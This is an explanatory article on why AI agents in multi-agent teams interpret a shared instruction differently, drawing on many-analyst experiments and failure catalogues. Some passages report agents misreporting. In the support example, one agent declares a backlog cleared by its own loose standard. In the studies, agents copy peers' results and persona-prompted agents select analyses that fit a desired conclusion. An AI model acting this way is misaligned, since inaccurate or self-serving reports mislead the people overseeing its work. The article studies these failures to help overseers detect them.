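# How to Tell When AI Agents Have Read the Same Instruction in Conflicting Ways

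## What it means for agents to read one instruction differently

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps, with tools such as web search or a customer database and some freedom to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools in a loop. Companies have begun to use multi-agent systems for research, programming and office tasks, and often a person gives the whole group one goal in one sentence. Each agent then has to work out what that sentence requires, and the agents do not always reach the same answer.

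Agents on a team usually have separate contexts. An agent's context is the text its model can draw on at a given moment: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the conversation so far, and any documents it has fetched. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several copies of the company's programming agent together, describes a typical arrangement. One lead agent starts the others and writes each of them an opening prompt. The new agents also load the project's common files, but they don't receive the lead's conversation history. If the user told the lead something important earlier, the others will have it only if the lead wrote it down for them.

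Coordinating software starts the agents, passes their messages and keeps track of tasks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes several common layouts inside a single organisation. An orchestrator agent may split the work among specialists, who generally cannot see the whole task. A looser group of agents may share one goal and discuss how to reach it. Or each department, such as HR, finance or IT, may run its own permanent agent, which interacts with the others only where their work overlaps. One organisation controls every agent in these layouts, and things can go wrong without any of them being hostile.

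The people or systems around the team fill two roles. The principal is the person or organisation whose instruction the agents are carrying out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word in roughly this sense. The overseer is whoever is responsible for noticing and correcting what goes wrong in the team. One person can be both, but often a manager writes the goal and an engineer watches the agents, and the engineer may know no better than the agents what the manager meant.

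### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's head of support gives three agents the same instruction: "Clear the support backlog by Friday without upsetting customers." There are 400 open tickets, and in 90 of them the customer has not written for ten days.

Agent A takes "cleared" to mean closed and closes 90 tickets, which reduces the number of open tickets from 400 to 310. Agent B takes it to mean that the customer has confirmed the problem is solved. It finds no confirmation on those 90 tickets and reopens them, which brings the number back to 400. Agent C counts a ticket as cleared after the first reply. Once every ticket has had a reply, it tells the head of support that the job is done.

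A sensible new employee could have made any of the three choices, and a dictionary would not settle which agent is right. The agents differ in their reading of the instruction, meaning what each takes it to require. A reading determines the scope of the work, how success is measured, what limits apply, which aim takes priority when two conflict, and when to stop.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
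|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open tickets, silent ones first | Every ticket without a confirmed solution, including closed ones | Tickets still waiting for a reply |
| Measure | Ticket closed | Customer confirms | First reply sent |
| Limit ("without upsetting customers") | Do not pester people who have gone quiet | Do not drop an unsolved problem | Do not leave anyone unanswered |
| Priority | Friday | The customer | Friday |
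| Stopping point | No open tickets | All customers have confirmed | All tickets have a reply |

A fork is a point where the instruction leaves open two or more defensible choices. "Cleared" and "upsetting" are both forks. "By Friday" is also a fork, since it could mean Thursday night or the end of Friday, but the agents could differ on it without doing harm.

An agent's "reading" of an instruction means the requirement its plans and actions appear to follow. The term need not imply that the model understands anything. Reid and colleagues use "planning" in the same way, to mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

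### What fills the gaps

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits something essential, so that a model can behave in several conflicting ways that all fit the words. Some underspecification is unavoidable, and developers want their models to handle it. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to look past the literal request to the person's final goals and to "background desiderata", standards the person would never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language already in use. They want Claude to ask when the ambiguity is genuine, but they also list needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among its possible faults. OpenAI likewise expects its models to fill in details in agentic work while controlling real-world side effects. An agent that picks a meaning for "cleared" and continues working is therefore doing more or less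 what its developer wants.

Agents fill the same gap in an instruction using different information, starting with their roles and tools. In Claude Code, a user can give each teammate its own standing instructions, tools and even model. An agent whose standing instructions focus on ticket volume has a reason to read "cleared" as closed. If an agent can close tickets but can't write to customers, it is unlikely to read the word as confirmed.

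Earlier conversation also affects how agents read an instruction, even when every agent receives the original wording. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gives a made-up example in which a lead agent splits the task "build a Flappy Bird clone" between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Yan argues that copying the full task to both would not be enough, because in a real system the task has usually developed over several turns of conversation, and the lead has looked things up before splitting it. Any of those details can change what the task means. Even two agents with the whole history may choose clashing visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan concludes that every action carries implicit decisions.

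Yan works at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, so this is a practitioner's experience rather than a measurement, but it has held up fairly well. Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that models had become much better at passing context to collaborators and that Cognition now ran multi-agent systems in production. In the systems that worked, one agent mostly did all the writing while others advised or reviewed. Lead agents still tended to act as though they and their subagents had the same information when they did not.

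The model itself supplies defaults too. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, then checked how often three models met the others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations. What to do about a customer who has gone quiet is a conditional requirement. The defaults were also unsteady. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones, and a move from one version of GPT-4o to the next made output 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

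Those models are old, and each worked alone, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's teams. The stronger models in the study guessed more of the missing requirements, and current ones probably guess even more. But if the company has a private meaning for "cleared", a model can't work it out from general ability alone.

Finally, agents can differ by chance. A language model picks its words partly by random sampling, and Reid and colleagues note that an agent may therefore respond or act differently under identical conditions. Anthropic found that the agents in its research system made different decisions from run to run on identical prompts. Even two copies of one model with the same role and tools can therefore read an instruction differently.

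### Why nobody asks

Requirements engineers, who establish and write down what a software system must do, met this problem among people long before AI agents existed. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) describes its worst form, "unrecognized disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, unaware that the text has others. It cites a list by the consultant Don Gause that ranks unrecognized disambiguation among the five most important sources of requirements failure, alongside better-known ones such as unmanaged conflict and unclear responsibilities.

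A reader who sees only one meaning in an ambiguous instruction, unlike one who notices both, has no reason to ask which was intended. Two programmers may then write the two halves of an interface on different assumptions, each confident that their code behaves correctly. Berry and colleagues add that the problem gets worse when the author can't be reached, and give a will as the extreme case. An agent team working overnight is in a somewhat similar position, since the person who instructed it may be unavailable.

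*Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) discusses a requirement that pumps stop when the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so the requirement could refer to the mean level over the past four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives large values extra weight) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. Suppose waves swing the level between 95 and 115 metres every two seconds. The pumps would stop if the requirement referred to the mean, which is about 105 metres. Under the engineers' reading, they would keep running because the minimum is 95, even though the water reaches 115 metres every two seconds.

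Kamsties and colleagues write that the root mean square would have been the standard choice in many other branches of engineering. A reader's background determines how they interpret a requirement, much as an agent's role and context determine how it interprets an instruction. They also report that one requirements document contained 4 ambiguities of language and 54 that only a reader who knew the project could see. "Cleared" is the second kind, so correcting the grammar would not fix it. They argue that asking readers whether a requirement is ambiguous doesn't help much either, because the difficulty is that readers aren't aware of the ambiguity.

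All of this concerns human readers. The mechanism inside a language model could be quite different, because a model may well be able to list three meanings of "cleared" when asked and still build its plan on one when nobody asks. An overseer would see the same result either way, a plan that contains one meaning and no sign that there was a choice.

### A definition in symbols

Acharya (2026), in *Semantic Consensus*, offers a formal definition for teams of agents. Let O be the shared objective and Cᵢ the context of agent i, which includes its system prompt (the standing instructions), skill definitions, tool descriptions, conversation history and any company data it has retrieved. The agent derives an interpretation, Iᵢ(O, Cᵢ), which turns the objective into a planned sequence of actions, πᵢ. Now take a second agent, j, and apply both plans to the starting state of the system, S₀:

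S′ = apply(πᵢ, πⱼ, S₀)

The two agents show what Acharya calls "semantic intent divergence" when the combined state S′ is invalid for at least one of three reasons: their actions logically contradict each other, the company's process provides no way to reach that state, or the state violates company policy.

Every agent receives the same objective, so O has no subscript. Any difference must come from the context Cᵢ or from the agent's own way of interpreting, Iᵢ, which includes the choice of model and random variation from sampling. The definition is based on results rather than wording, so two agents can describe the instruction quite differently without diverging, as long as their plans are compatible.

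This definition is useful, but it is too wide for an overseer because it doesn't require the readings to differ. Two agents who understand "ship the orders" identically can both promise the last box in the warehouse. It is also too narrow, since it covers actions but not reports. Agent C's message to the head of support alters no ticket, so S′ may be valid, yet the message could do more damage than anything A and B did if it persuades people to stop looking. A better test is whether the readings can all be carried out, and all be reported as done, without one defeating another. Readings that fail this test are conflicting readings. The test still misses a shared misreading, such as when all three agents take "cleared" to mean closed and the head of support meant solved, because the agents' readings don't conflict with each other.

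Acharya sorts conflicts into three kinds:

- **Contradictory intent.** One agent approves a loan and another rejects it. A and B are in this position over the 90 silent tickets.
- **Competition for a resource.** One agent allocates 50 units of stock and another allocates 40, when there are only 60. In the support case, A and B might each plan to send 40 tickets to a technician who has time for 50.
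- **Broken preconditions**, which Acharya terms causal violation. One agent cancels an order that another is about to ship. Likewise B might schedule a message for Thursday that the system can send only on an open ticket, and A might close the ticket on Wednesday.

The boundaries between the kinds are loose. Acharya uses a stock shortage to illustrate the second kind, then uses it again for the third, where a shipment is planned using goods already promised elsewhere. The scheme comes from case studies and an earlier catalogue of agent failures, and Acharya doesn't report how often each kind occurs in practice. The accompanying detection software has so far run only on simulated agents.

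### Differences of other kinds

Plenty of disagreement in a team has nothing to do with conflicting readings, and the remedy depends on which sort it is.

Division of labour is the most harmless kind of difference. Anthropic suggests having three agents review one code change, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage. They apply different criteria by design, and the lead agent combines their findings. Other differences waste work without causing real conflict. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Their different readings led to repeated work and a gap in coverage, but the findings could all have gone into one report.

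Agents can also agree on what the instruction requires but disagree about the facts. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) similarly separates differences in interpretation and ethical values from differences in knowledge and goals. If A and B both took "cleared" to mean solved, and only A had seen the log showing that the repair worked, showing B the log would settle the disagreement. If they disagreed about what "cleared" means, the log wouldn't help, and only the principal could settle it.

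Sometimes the agents were given different instructions. If the head of support had told B on Tuesday never to leave a ticket closed without confirmation, B would be following an instruction that A never received. This could easily happen in Claude Code, because the lead writes a separate prompt for each teammate and the user can message any of them directly. An overseer should compare the texts the agents received before concluding that they interpreted the same instruction differently.

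Execution errors are also distinct from differences in reading. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour (2025) treat them as a separate risk, since a model may understand the task and still carry it out badly. If A sets out to close the 90 silent tickets but a faulty filter closes 120, its reading explains 90 of the closures and the filter explains the other 30.

Run-to-run noise is the hardest to rule out, because chance can also affect how an agent reads an instruction. Suppose A, given the same instruction ten times from the same starting point, closes the silent tickets in six runs and leaves them alone in four. A then has no settled reading, and comparing a single run of A with a single run of B could wrongly suggest that the two agents consistently read the instruction in opposite ways. The tickets would still be damaged, and defining "cleared" might prevent that, but reassigning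 roles would not.

These categories overlap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed debates between agents and let each one carry several labels, because a failure often had more than one cause. People who sort such cases will not always agree, and neither will models. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a score corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. If two judges agree on 80 cases out of 100 and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

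## How far apart agents end up when given the same question

Agents in a working team differ in their roles, tools and knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from the instruction itself. Researchers can get a better estimate by giving many agents the same question and data, having them work separately, and comparing their answers. Any differences then come from choices the question left open, the model's tendencies, or chance.

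The design comes from studies of human researchers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a well-known case from 2018, in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that a later project in finance, with 164 teams, took about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558.

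### One word, two opposite answers

Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents in Claude Code, 100 on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on its Opus 4.6. Every agent had the same record of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The instruction sheet listed six topics: market efficiency, the quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices), the realized spread (a related measure of trading cost), trading volume, volatility, and the effect of trades on prices. For each topic, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average yearly change, and test whether that change differed from zero. Each agent worked in a sealed container because, in trial runs without the seal, agents had found and copied one another's results.

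The clearest disagreement was over trading volume. Sixty of the 150 agents counted the number of shares traded, while others counted their value in dollars. The agents that counted shares found that volume fell by 4.6% a year, and those that counted dollars found it rose by 6.1% a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade and fewer shares could be worth more in total. All 150 estimates were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so an overseer who read only one report would have seen a firm answer and no sign that dozens of other agents had found the opposite.

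Gao and Xiao measure the spread with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. For volume, it was 10.69 percentage points a year across all agents, but between 0.11 and 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice between dollars and shares, so almost all of the spread came from how they interpreted "volume".

A statistic called R-squared (R²) puts a number on this. It gives the share of the total variation that disappears when an analyst sorts the agents by one choice and compares each agent only with others that chose the same way:

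R² = 1 − (variation within the groups) / (total variation)

Variation here is the sum of squared distances from the mean. Suppose four agents report yearly changes of +7, +5, −4 and −6. The squared distances from their mean of 0.5 add up to 125. The two agents with positive results counted dollars, and the other two counted shares. The squared distances from each pair's own mean, +6 and −5, add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/125, or about 0.97.

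The same agents can also be sorted by whether they used logarithms. If the agents that reported +7 and −4 used them and the other two did not, the pairs have means of +1.5 and −0.5. The squared distances from these means still add up to 121, and R² is about 0.03. The choice between dollars and shares therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement, while the use of logarithms explains hardly any. In the real experiment, the choice between dollars and shares had an R² of 0.95.

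An overseer could use the same calculation to find the word in an instruction that causes agents to diverge. They would run the instruction through a few dozen separate copies of the agent in a test environment, note the choices each one made, and calculate R² for every choice. The word that led to the choice with the highest R² is the first one to define. In the earlier support backlog example, the outcome could be the number of tickets each agent would report as cleared. Gao and Xiao used the method on research questions, so applying it to workplace instructions is an extrapolation.

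R² shows where the disagreement comes from but not whether it is large enough to matter. The six topics behaved quite differently:

| Topic | Interquartile range, all agents | Range among agents that made the same main choice | Main choice | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 0.17 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithm or plain level | 0.88 |
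| Realized spread | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 0.14 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 0.95 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithm or plain level | 0.21 |
| Effect of trades on prices | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59, leaving out one group of six agents | Type of measure | 0.62 |

For the quoted spread, the agents disagreed little, and one choice explains most of that disagreement. For volatility, R² is only 0.21, yet the interquartile range falls by more than three quarters when agents are compared only with others that made the same choice. This is probably because squaring gives a few extreme estimates a great deal of weight, while the interquartile range ignores them. It therefore makes sense to look at both measures rather than R² alone.

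The spread in results is hardest to explain for market efficiency. Agents that measured efficiency by autocorrelation (how well one price movement predicts the next) got a median change of +1.6% a year if they used absolute values and −0.6% if they kept the plus and minus signs. But no single choice explained much of the overall spread, and grouping the agents by the main choice hardly narrowed it.

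Agents that choose dollars interpret "volume" differently from agents that choose shares. Whether to take logarithms is closer to a difference in method, between agents that agree on what to measure. A principal could remove most of the disagreement about volume by adding one word to the instruction, but would need to add several rules to do the same for market efficiency. The sheet also told agents to propose their own measure, which left room for more variety than an ordinary instruction would.

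### What review and good examples did

In the second stage, two reviewer agents, one running on each model, scored every report and wrote criticisms, and the original agent revised its work. About 42% of the agents changed a measure, and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every topic. On volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it.

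A plausible explanation is that the reviewers were asked for weaknesses in the econometric strategy, which can be sound whether an agent analyses dollars or shares. They were not asked which one the question meant. Gao and Xiao tried only one round of review with simple prompts, and note that a more elaborate set-up might do better.

In the third stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. Within the families of measures that agents converged on, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top-rated reports. On volume, though, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and attributed the convergence to imitation, which is a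 problem for settling conflicts by letting agents read each other's work.

### Habits of different models

Much of the spread came from differences between models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over long and short periods. Although the two models come from the same company, their estimates differed significantly on all six topics.

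Gao and Xiao also gave the first stage to 35 agents running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Thirty-four of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume was only 1.69 points. The one agent that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8% a year, close to what the Claude agents that counted dollars had found.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) measures how contested a fork is by its "effective number of options", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the options. Two equal camps give 2. The Codex split of 34 to 1 gives 1.06, because almost all of those agents chose the same option. A split of 60 to 90 would give 1.92.

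An overseer with a team of only Codex agents would therefore have seen near-unanimity about "volume", although the word was still ambiguous. If the principal had meant dollars, almost the whole team would have misread it in the same way. Adding a second model to a test run is an easy way to expose some of these cases, but not all of them. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line by the same standard method, and none used an approach based on relative changes that 58% of the human finance teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instruction sheet may be partly responsible.

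Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether agents make research more uniform. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT 5.5) 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. The Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates and the Codex runs 359. The researchers compared analyses by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices two analyses share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.70 between Codex analyses and about 0.45 both between Claude Code analyses and between human ones. Codex was therefore more uniform than the human teams, and Claude Code was about as varied as they were.

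The two agents also had opposite defaults for "immigration", which can mean the stock of immigrants living in a country or the flow of new arrivals. Claude Code's main analysis put both in one equation, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. Codex analysed them separately. None of the 342 human analyses in the comparison used both together as the main measures. Despite these different choices, both agents' estimates were fairly close to the human ones on most outcomes. The clearest exception was a combined scale of social-policy support.

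Models also diverge on simpler tasks. In *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, Al-Masri (2026) asked five models to name and rank ten web services for each of 15 purposes. The average Jaccard similarity between two models was about 0.36, which means that two lists of ten shared roughly five entries. The models agreed more on weather services than on tools that detect the sentiment of a text. Al-Masri collected one list per model and purpose, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Different lists of useful services also need not conflict.

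### Disagreement that survives a definition

If the word "volume" is the problem, a natural remedy is to define it. Bertran and colleagues told every agent from the start exactly which quantity to estimate, such as the difference in red-card risk between football players with dark and light skin, after adjusting for other factors. They ran four models on three datasets: the football data, an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, and a long-running American election survey. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor that looked for invented results and invalid methods.

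Defining the measure did not end the disagreement. In the election data, the accepted runs included both positive and negative estimates of the same quantity. The agents still had to decide which variables to adjust for, which years to combine and how to calculate the uncertainty.

Balaji and colleagues went back to 204 of the football runs, added 19 analyses by human teams, and listed the choices in the code. They found 317 forks, but only 17 were both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and seriously contested (with an effective number of options above 1.5). Choices at these forks together explained about half of the variation in whether the agents judged the claim supported (R² = 0.49). The most influential choice was how to estimate the standard errors, a detail that few principals would think to specify in an instruction.

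The figure of 0.49 also somewhat overstates how well the choices explain the results. When Balaji and colleagues tested the choices on runs left out of the calculation, R² fell to 0.29. An overseer who tries dozens of possible forks on a few dozen runs will find some that seem to explain the results only by chance, so it helps to set a few runs aside as a check. Balaji and colleagues also found that the agents' written reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in their code, and the human reports about 53%, so an overseer who reads only the reports may miss some forks.

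In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) chose a task closer to office work. They asked six models to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify people who had been reappointed, and test whether departments with more appointments had higher reappointment rates. They wrote the steps much as a manager might for a junior analyst. They ran each model ten times on every combination of two prompt styles and four randomness settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

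The results fell into clusters, and identical settings sometimes gave different answers even with the randomness set to zero. The differences came mostly from how the models prepared the data. They sorted the records differently, so they treated different appointments as the first, and they handled missing department names in different ways. Some left out whole files, which looks more like an error than an interpretation of the question. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had. The models wrote their code in one attempt and, unlike an agent, could not inspect the results and correct their mistakes.

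More detailed instructions do seem to bring agents' results closer together. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around that team's original result. This is only one example, but it suggests that an instruction can narrow the spread considerably if it covers the choices that matter.

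### Beliefs and wishes in the prompt

Agents on a team often have different standing instructions, and some of these convey an attitude towards the task. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested the effect of such attitudes by changing one short paragraph in the prompt. Some agents had a persona that believed immigration strengthens support for the welfare state, and others had one that believed the opposite. All received the same data and the same request to analyse it rigorously. The researchers ran the same test on coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, with 20 agents per persona on each question.

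Every agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then picked one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap between the average reports of agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The gap between the agents was close to zero in the first round, grew as they decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. Their notes show how two agents diverged after getting nearly identical negative results from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent recorded consistent evidence of harm, while the pro-immigration agent attributed the result to other differences between countries and added controls.

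Checking each report separately would not have caught the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts looked at 40 of them and passed 31 by majority.

The choice between stock and flow mattered here too. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants were much less likely to reach a positive conclusion, and those that used the flow were much more likely to. But unlike in the case of dollars and shares, no single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones. A program that used all the choices together could predict the sign well. Given one positive and one negative analysis, it rated the positive one as more likely to be positive about 92% of the time. So if no single choice has a high R², an overseer should test combinations before attributing the disagreement to chance.

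Other researchers found weaker effects of belief. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents an anti-immigration view on the same question but detected no change in the average estimates or the verdicts. Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences between agents that expected a claim to be true and agents that expected it to be false. Miao and colleagues may have found a stronger effect because they made each agent produce 100 analyses and pick one, which gave the agent's preference more opportunity to influence the result. The models and prompts also differed, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

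Asking openly for a particular result had a much larger effect. Bertran and colleagues found that the share of runs supporting the claim differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and one told to find support. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Of its 20 plans, 12 set no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared support. Codex went only from three runs in favour to five. When nobody has fixed the standard of success beforehand, the same numbers can lead to opposite reports, and an agent can declare a job done by its own standard.

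### Where agents agree

Agents can reach similar results when it is clear what to measure. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the Claude and Codex agents both had a median fall in the quoted spread of 6.2% a year, and their medians for volatility were 3.1% and 2.9%.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a good deal of consistency in ordinary tool use. Six models each carried out 19 tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the details the agents entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. Those details scored 0.72 on clear tasks and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

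The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four vague tasks, and they were not vague versions of the clear ones. Many of the differences were harmless. Variation in the sequence of tools predicted failure, but variation in the details did not. When agents diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, so it makes sense to start by comparing their opening actions.

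*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of agreement. The experiment put two to six simulated robots on a grid with the same number of goals. Each robot had its own copy of a language model and had to reach a different goal, and the team's score depended on when the last robot arrived. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two chose the same goal, each had to name the robot that should get it, without discussion.

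In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team needs 8 steps if robot 1 takes G because it is closer, but only 5 if robot 2 takes G. Both copies of the model chose robot 2 to take G.

Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 reached 96.6% and 99.0%, while two of Meta's Llama models reached 70.7% and 60.6%. Two robots choosing at random would agree half the time. All the models were small enough to run on local machines, so small size alone did not prevent coordination.

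This is evidence against the idea that separate agents need to talk before they can act compatibly. But the set-up removed most of the reasons for conflicting readings. The robots ran identical copies of one model with the randomness set to zero. The prompt included this information, the distances and an explanation of how the team would score, so the robots didn't have to work out what "reach a goal" meant. The result is better evidence of how well agents coordinate once the instruction is clear than of how similarly they interpret an unclear one. It gives an overseer a good reason to state the measure of success and give every agent the same facts.

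### From separate analysts to a team

The agents in the many-analyst experiments worked separately, so they could not interfere with each other's work. One agent could report that volume rose in dollars and another that it fell in shares, and both could be correct. These experiments show how far readings can differ, but they cannot show how often the differences make agents interfere with each other. Measuring that requires agents that act on the same tickets, files or stock.

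The size of the spread may not be the same in practice either. Researchers tend to choose questions that experts already disagree on, which probably makes the differences larger than they would be for routine work. But most of these experiments gave every agent the same role and background, and agents on a real team would differ in both, which could widen the spread. None of the experiments used the strongest models now available, and newer models may well have different defaults.

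Contact between agents could also bring their readings closer together without improving them. Gao and Xiao's agents copied from each other as soon as they could reach each other's files, and most real teams work in shared folders. An overseer who wants to know how differently a team's agents read an instruction should therefore collect each agent's reading before it can see the others'.

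## How conflicting readings appear in failed agent teams

Once agents share files, tickets or stock, one agent's reading of an instruction can damage another's work. Researchers have studied thousands of traces from agent teams, each the record of a run's messages, reasoning and actions, and sorted the failures by what went wrong, such as a broken requirement or an unanswered question. These categories don't show whether two agents understood an instruction differently, so the individual cases are more useful to an overseer than the published percentages, which don't measure how common conflicting readings are.

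### What the failure counts include

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure modes that many later researchers have used. Experts built it by reading 150 traces closely, then describing and grouping the failures they found. Their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the labels to a larger set, which now holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

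The final catalogue in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* attributes 44.2% of recorded failures to system design, 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% to verification (the checking of finished work). These are shares of recorded failures, not the proportion of teams that fail. An earlier version put misalignment at 36.9%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeated that figure in June. Neither misalignment figure measures conflicting readings specifically, because the category also includes agents that restart a conversation for no reason, ignore a colleague's input, or reason one way and act another. The traces also come from old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the shares are best treated as historical.

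Two of the 14 failure modes come closest to conflicting readings. One is disobeying the task specification, which accounts for 11.8% of the recorded failures. If the head of support in the earlier example had written "close no ticket until the customer confirms", Agent A would have disobeyed by closing the 90 silent tickets. But the actual instruction was to clear the backlog, and A and B each followed a defensible meaning of it. A judge who assumed that "cleared" meant solved would mark A as disobedient, while a judge who noticed both meanings might mark neither agent.

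The other is failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8%. It describes a single agent, but a conflict needs at least two. All three support agents could fail to ask and still read the instruction the same way. A judge who sees only one meaning of the instruction also won't notice that an agent should have asked.

The two figures add up to 18.6%, but this total is not an estimate of conflicting readings, or even an upper limit, because some may be counted in other categories. Agent C's early report that the job was done, for example, would probably count as a verification failure.

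Labels of this kind can also appear in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. An overseer who finds a suspicious pattern in a failed run should therefore check whether successful runs contain it too.

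Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, give some idea of how much of the misalignment category involves one agent misjudging another. They reviewed 242 of the traces labeled as misalignment and found only 39 (16%) in which an agent failed to account for another agent's role, knowledge or intentions and the trace showed what it should have done instead. They had already excluded 258 traces in which the second "agent" only ran code, and counting those would bring the share below 8%.

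In one of the 39 cases, a Coder agent put a time such as 09:30 in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A Tester agent then checked how the schedule behaved without checking the format. This resembles a difference in reading, but the scheduling software determines the right answer, while nothing comparable determines the meaning of "cleared". The count is probably low, since Ishfaq and Melo rejected traces in which a second cause was equally plausible. They also tried to train a small model on the cases, but the training changed the model too little to show whether this approach works.

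### Two agents in one program

Coding allows a more controlled test, because researchers can combine the agents' work and run it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source programs. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program, and each agent sees only its own feature. They work simultaneously on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any point. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. A pair succeeds only if every test passes.

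The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, so the features are always compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict unless someone adapts them to each other. For comparison, the researchers also assigned both features to a single agent.

Across all five models, pairs of agents completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

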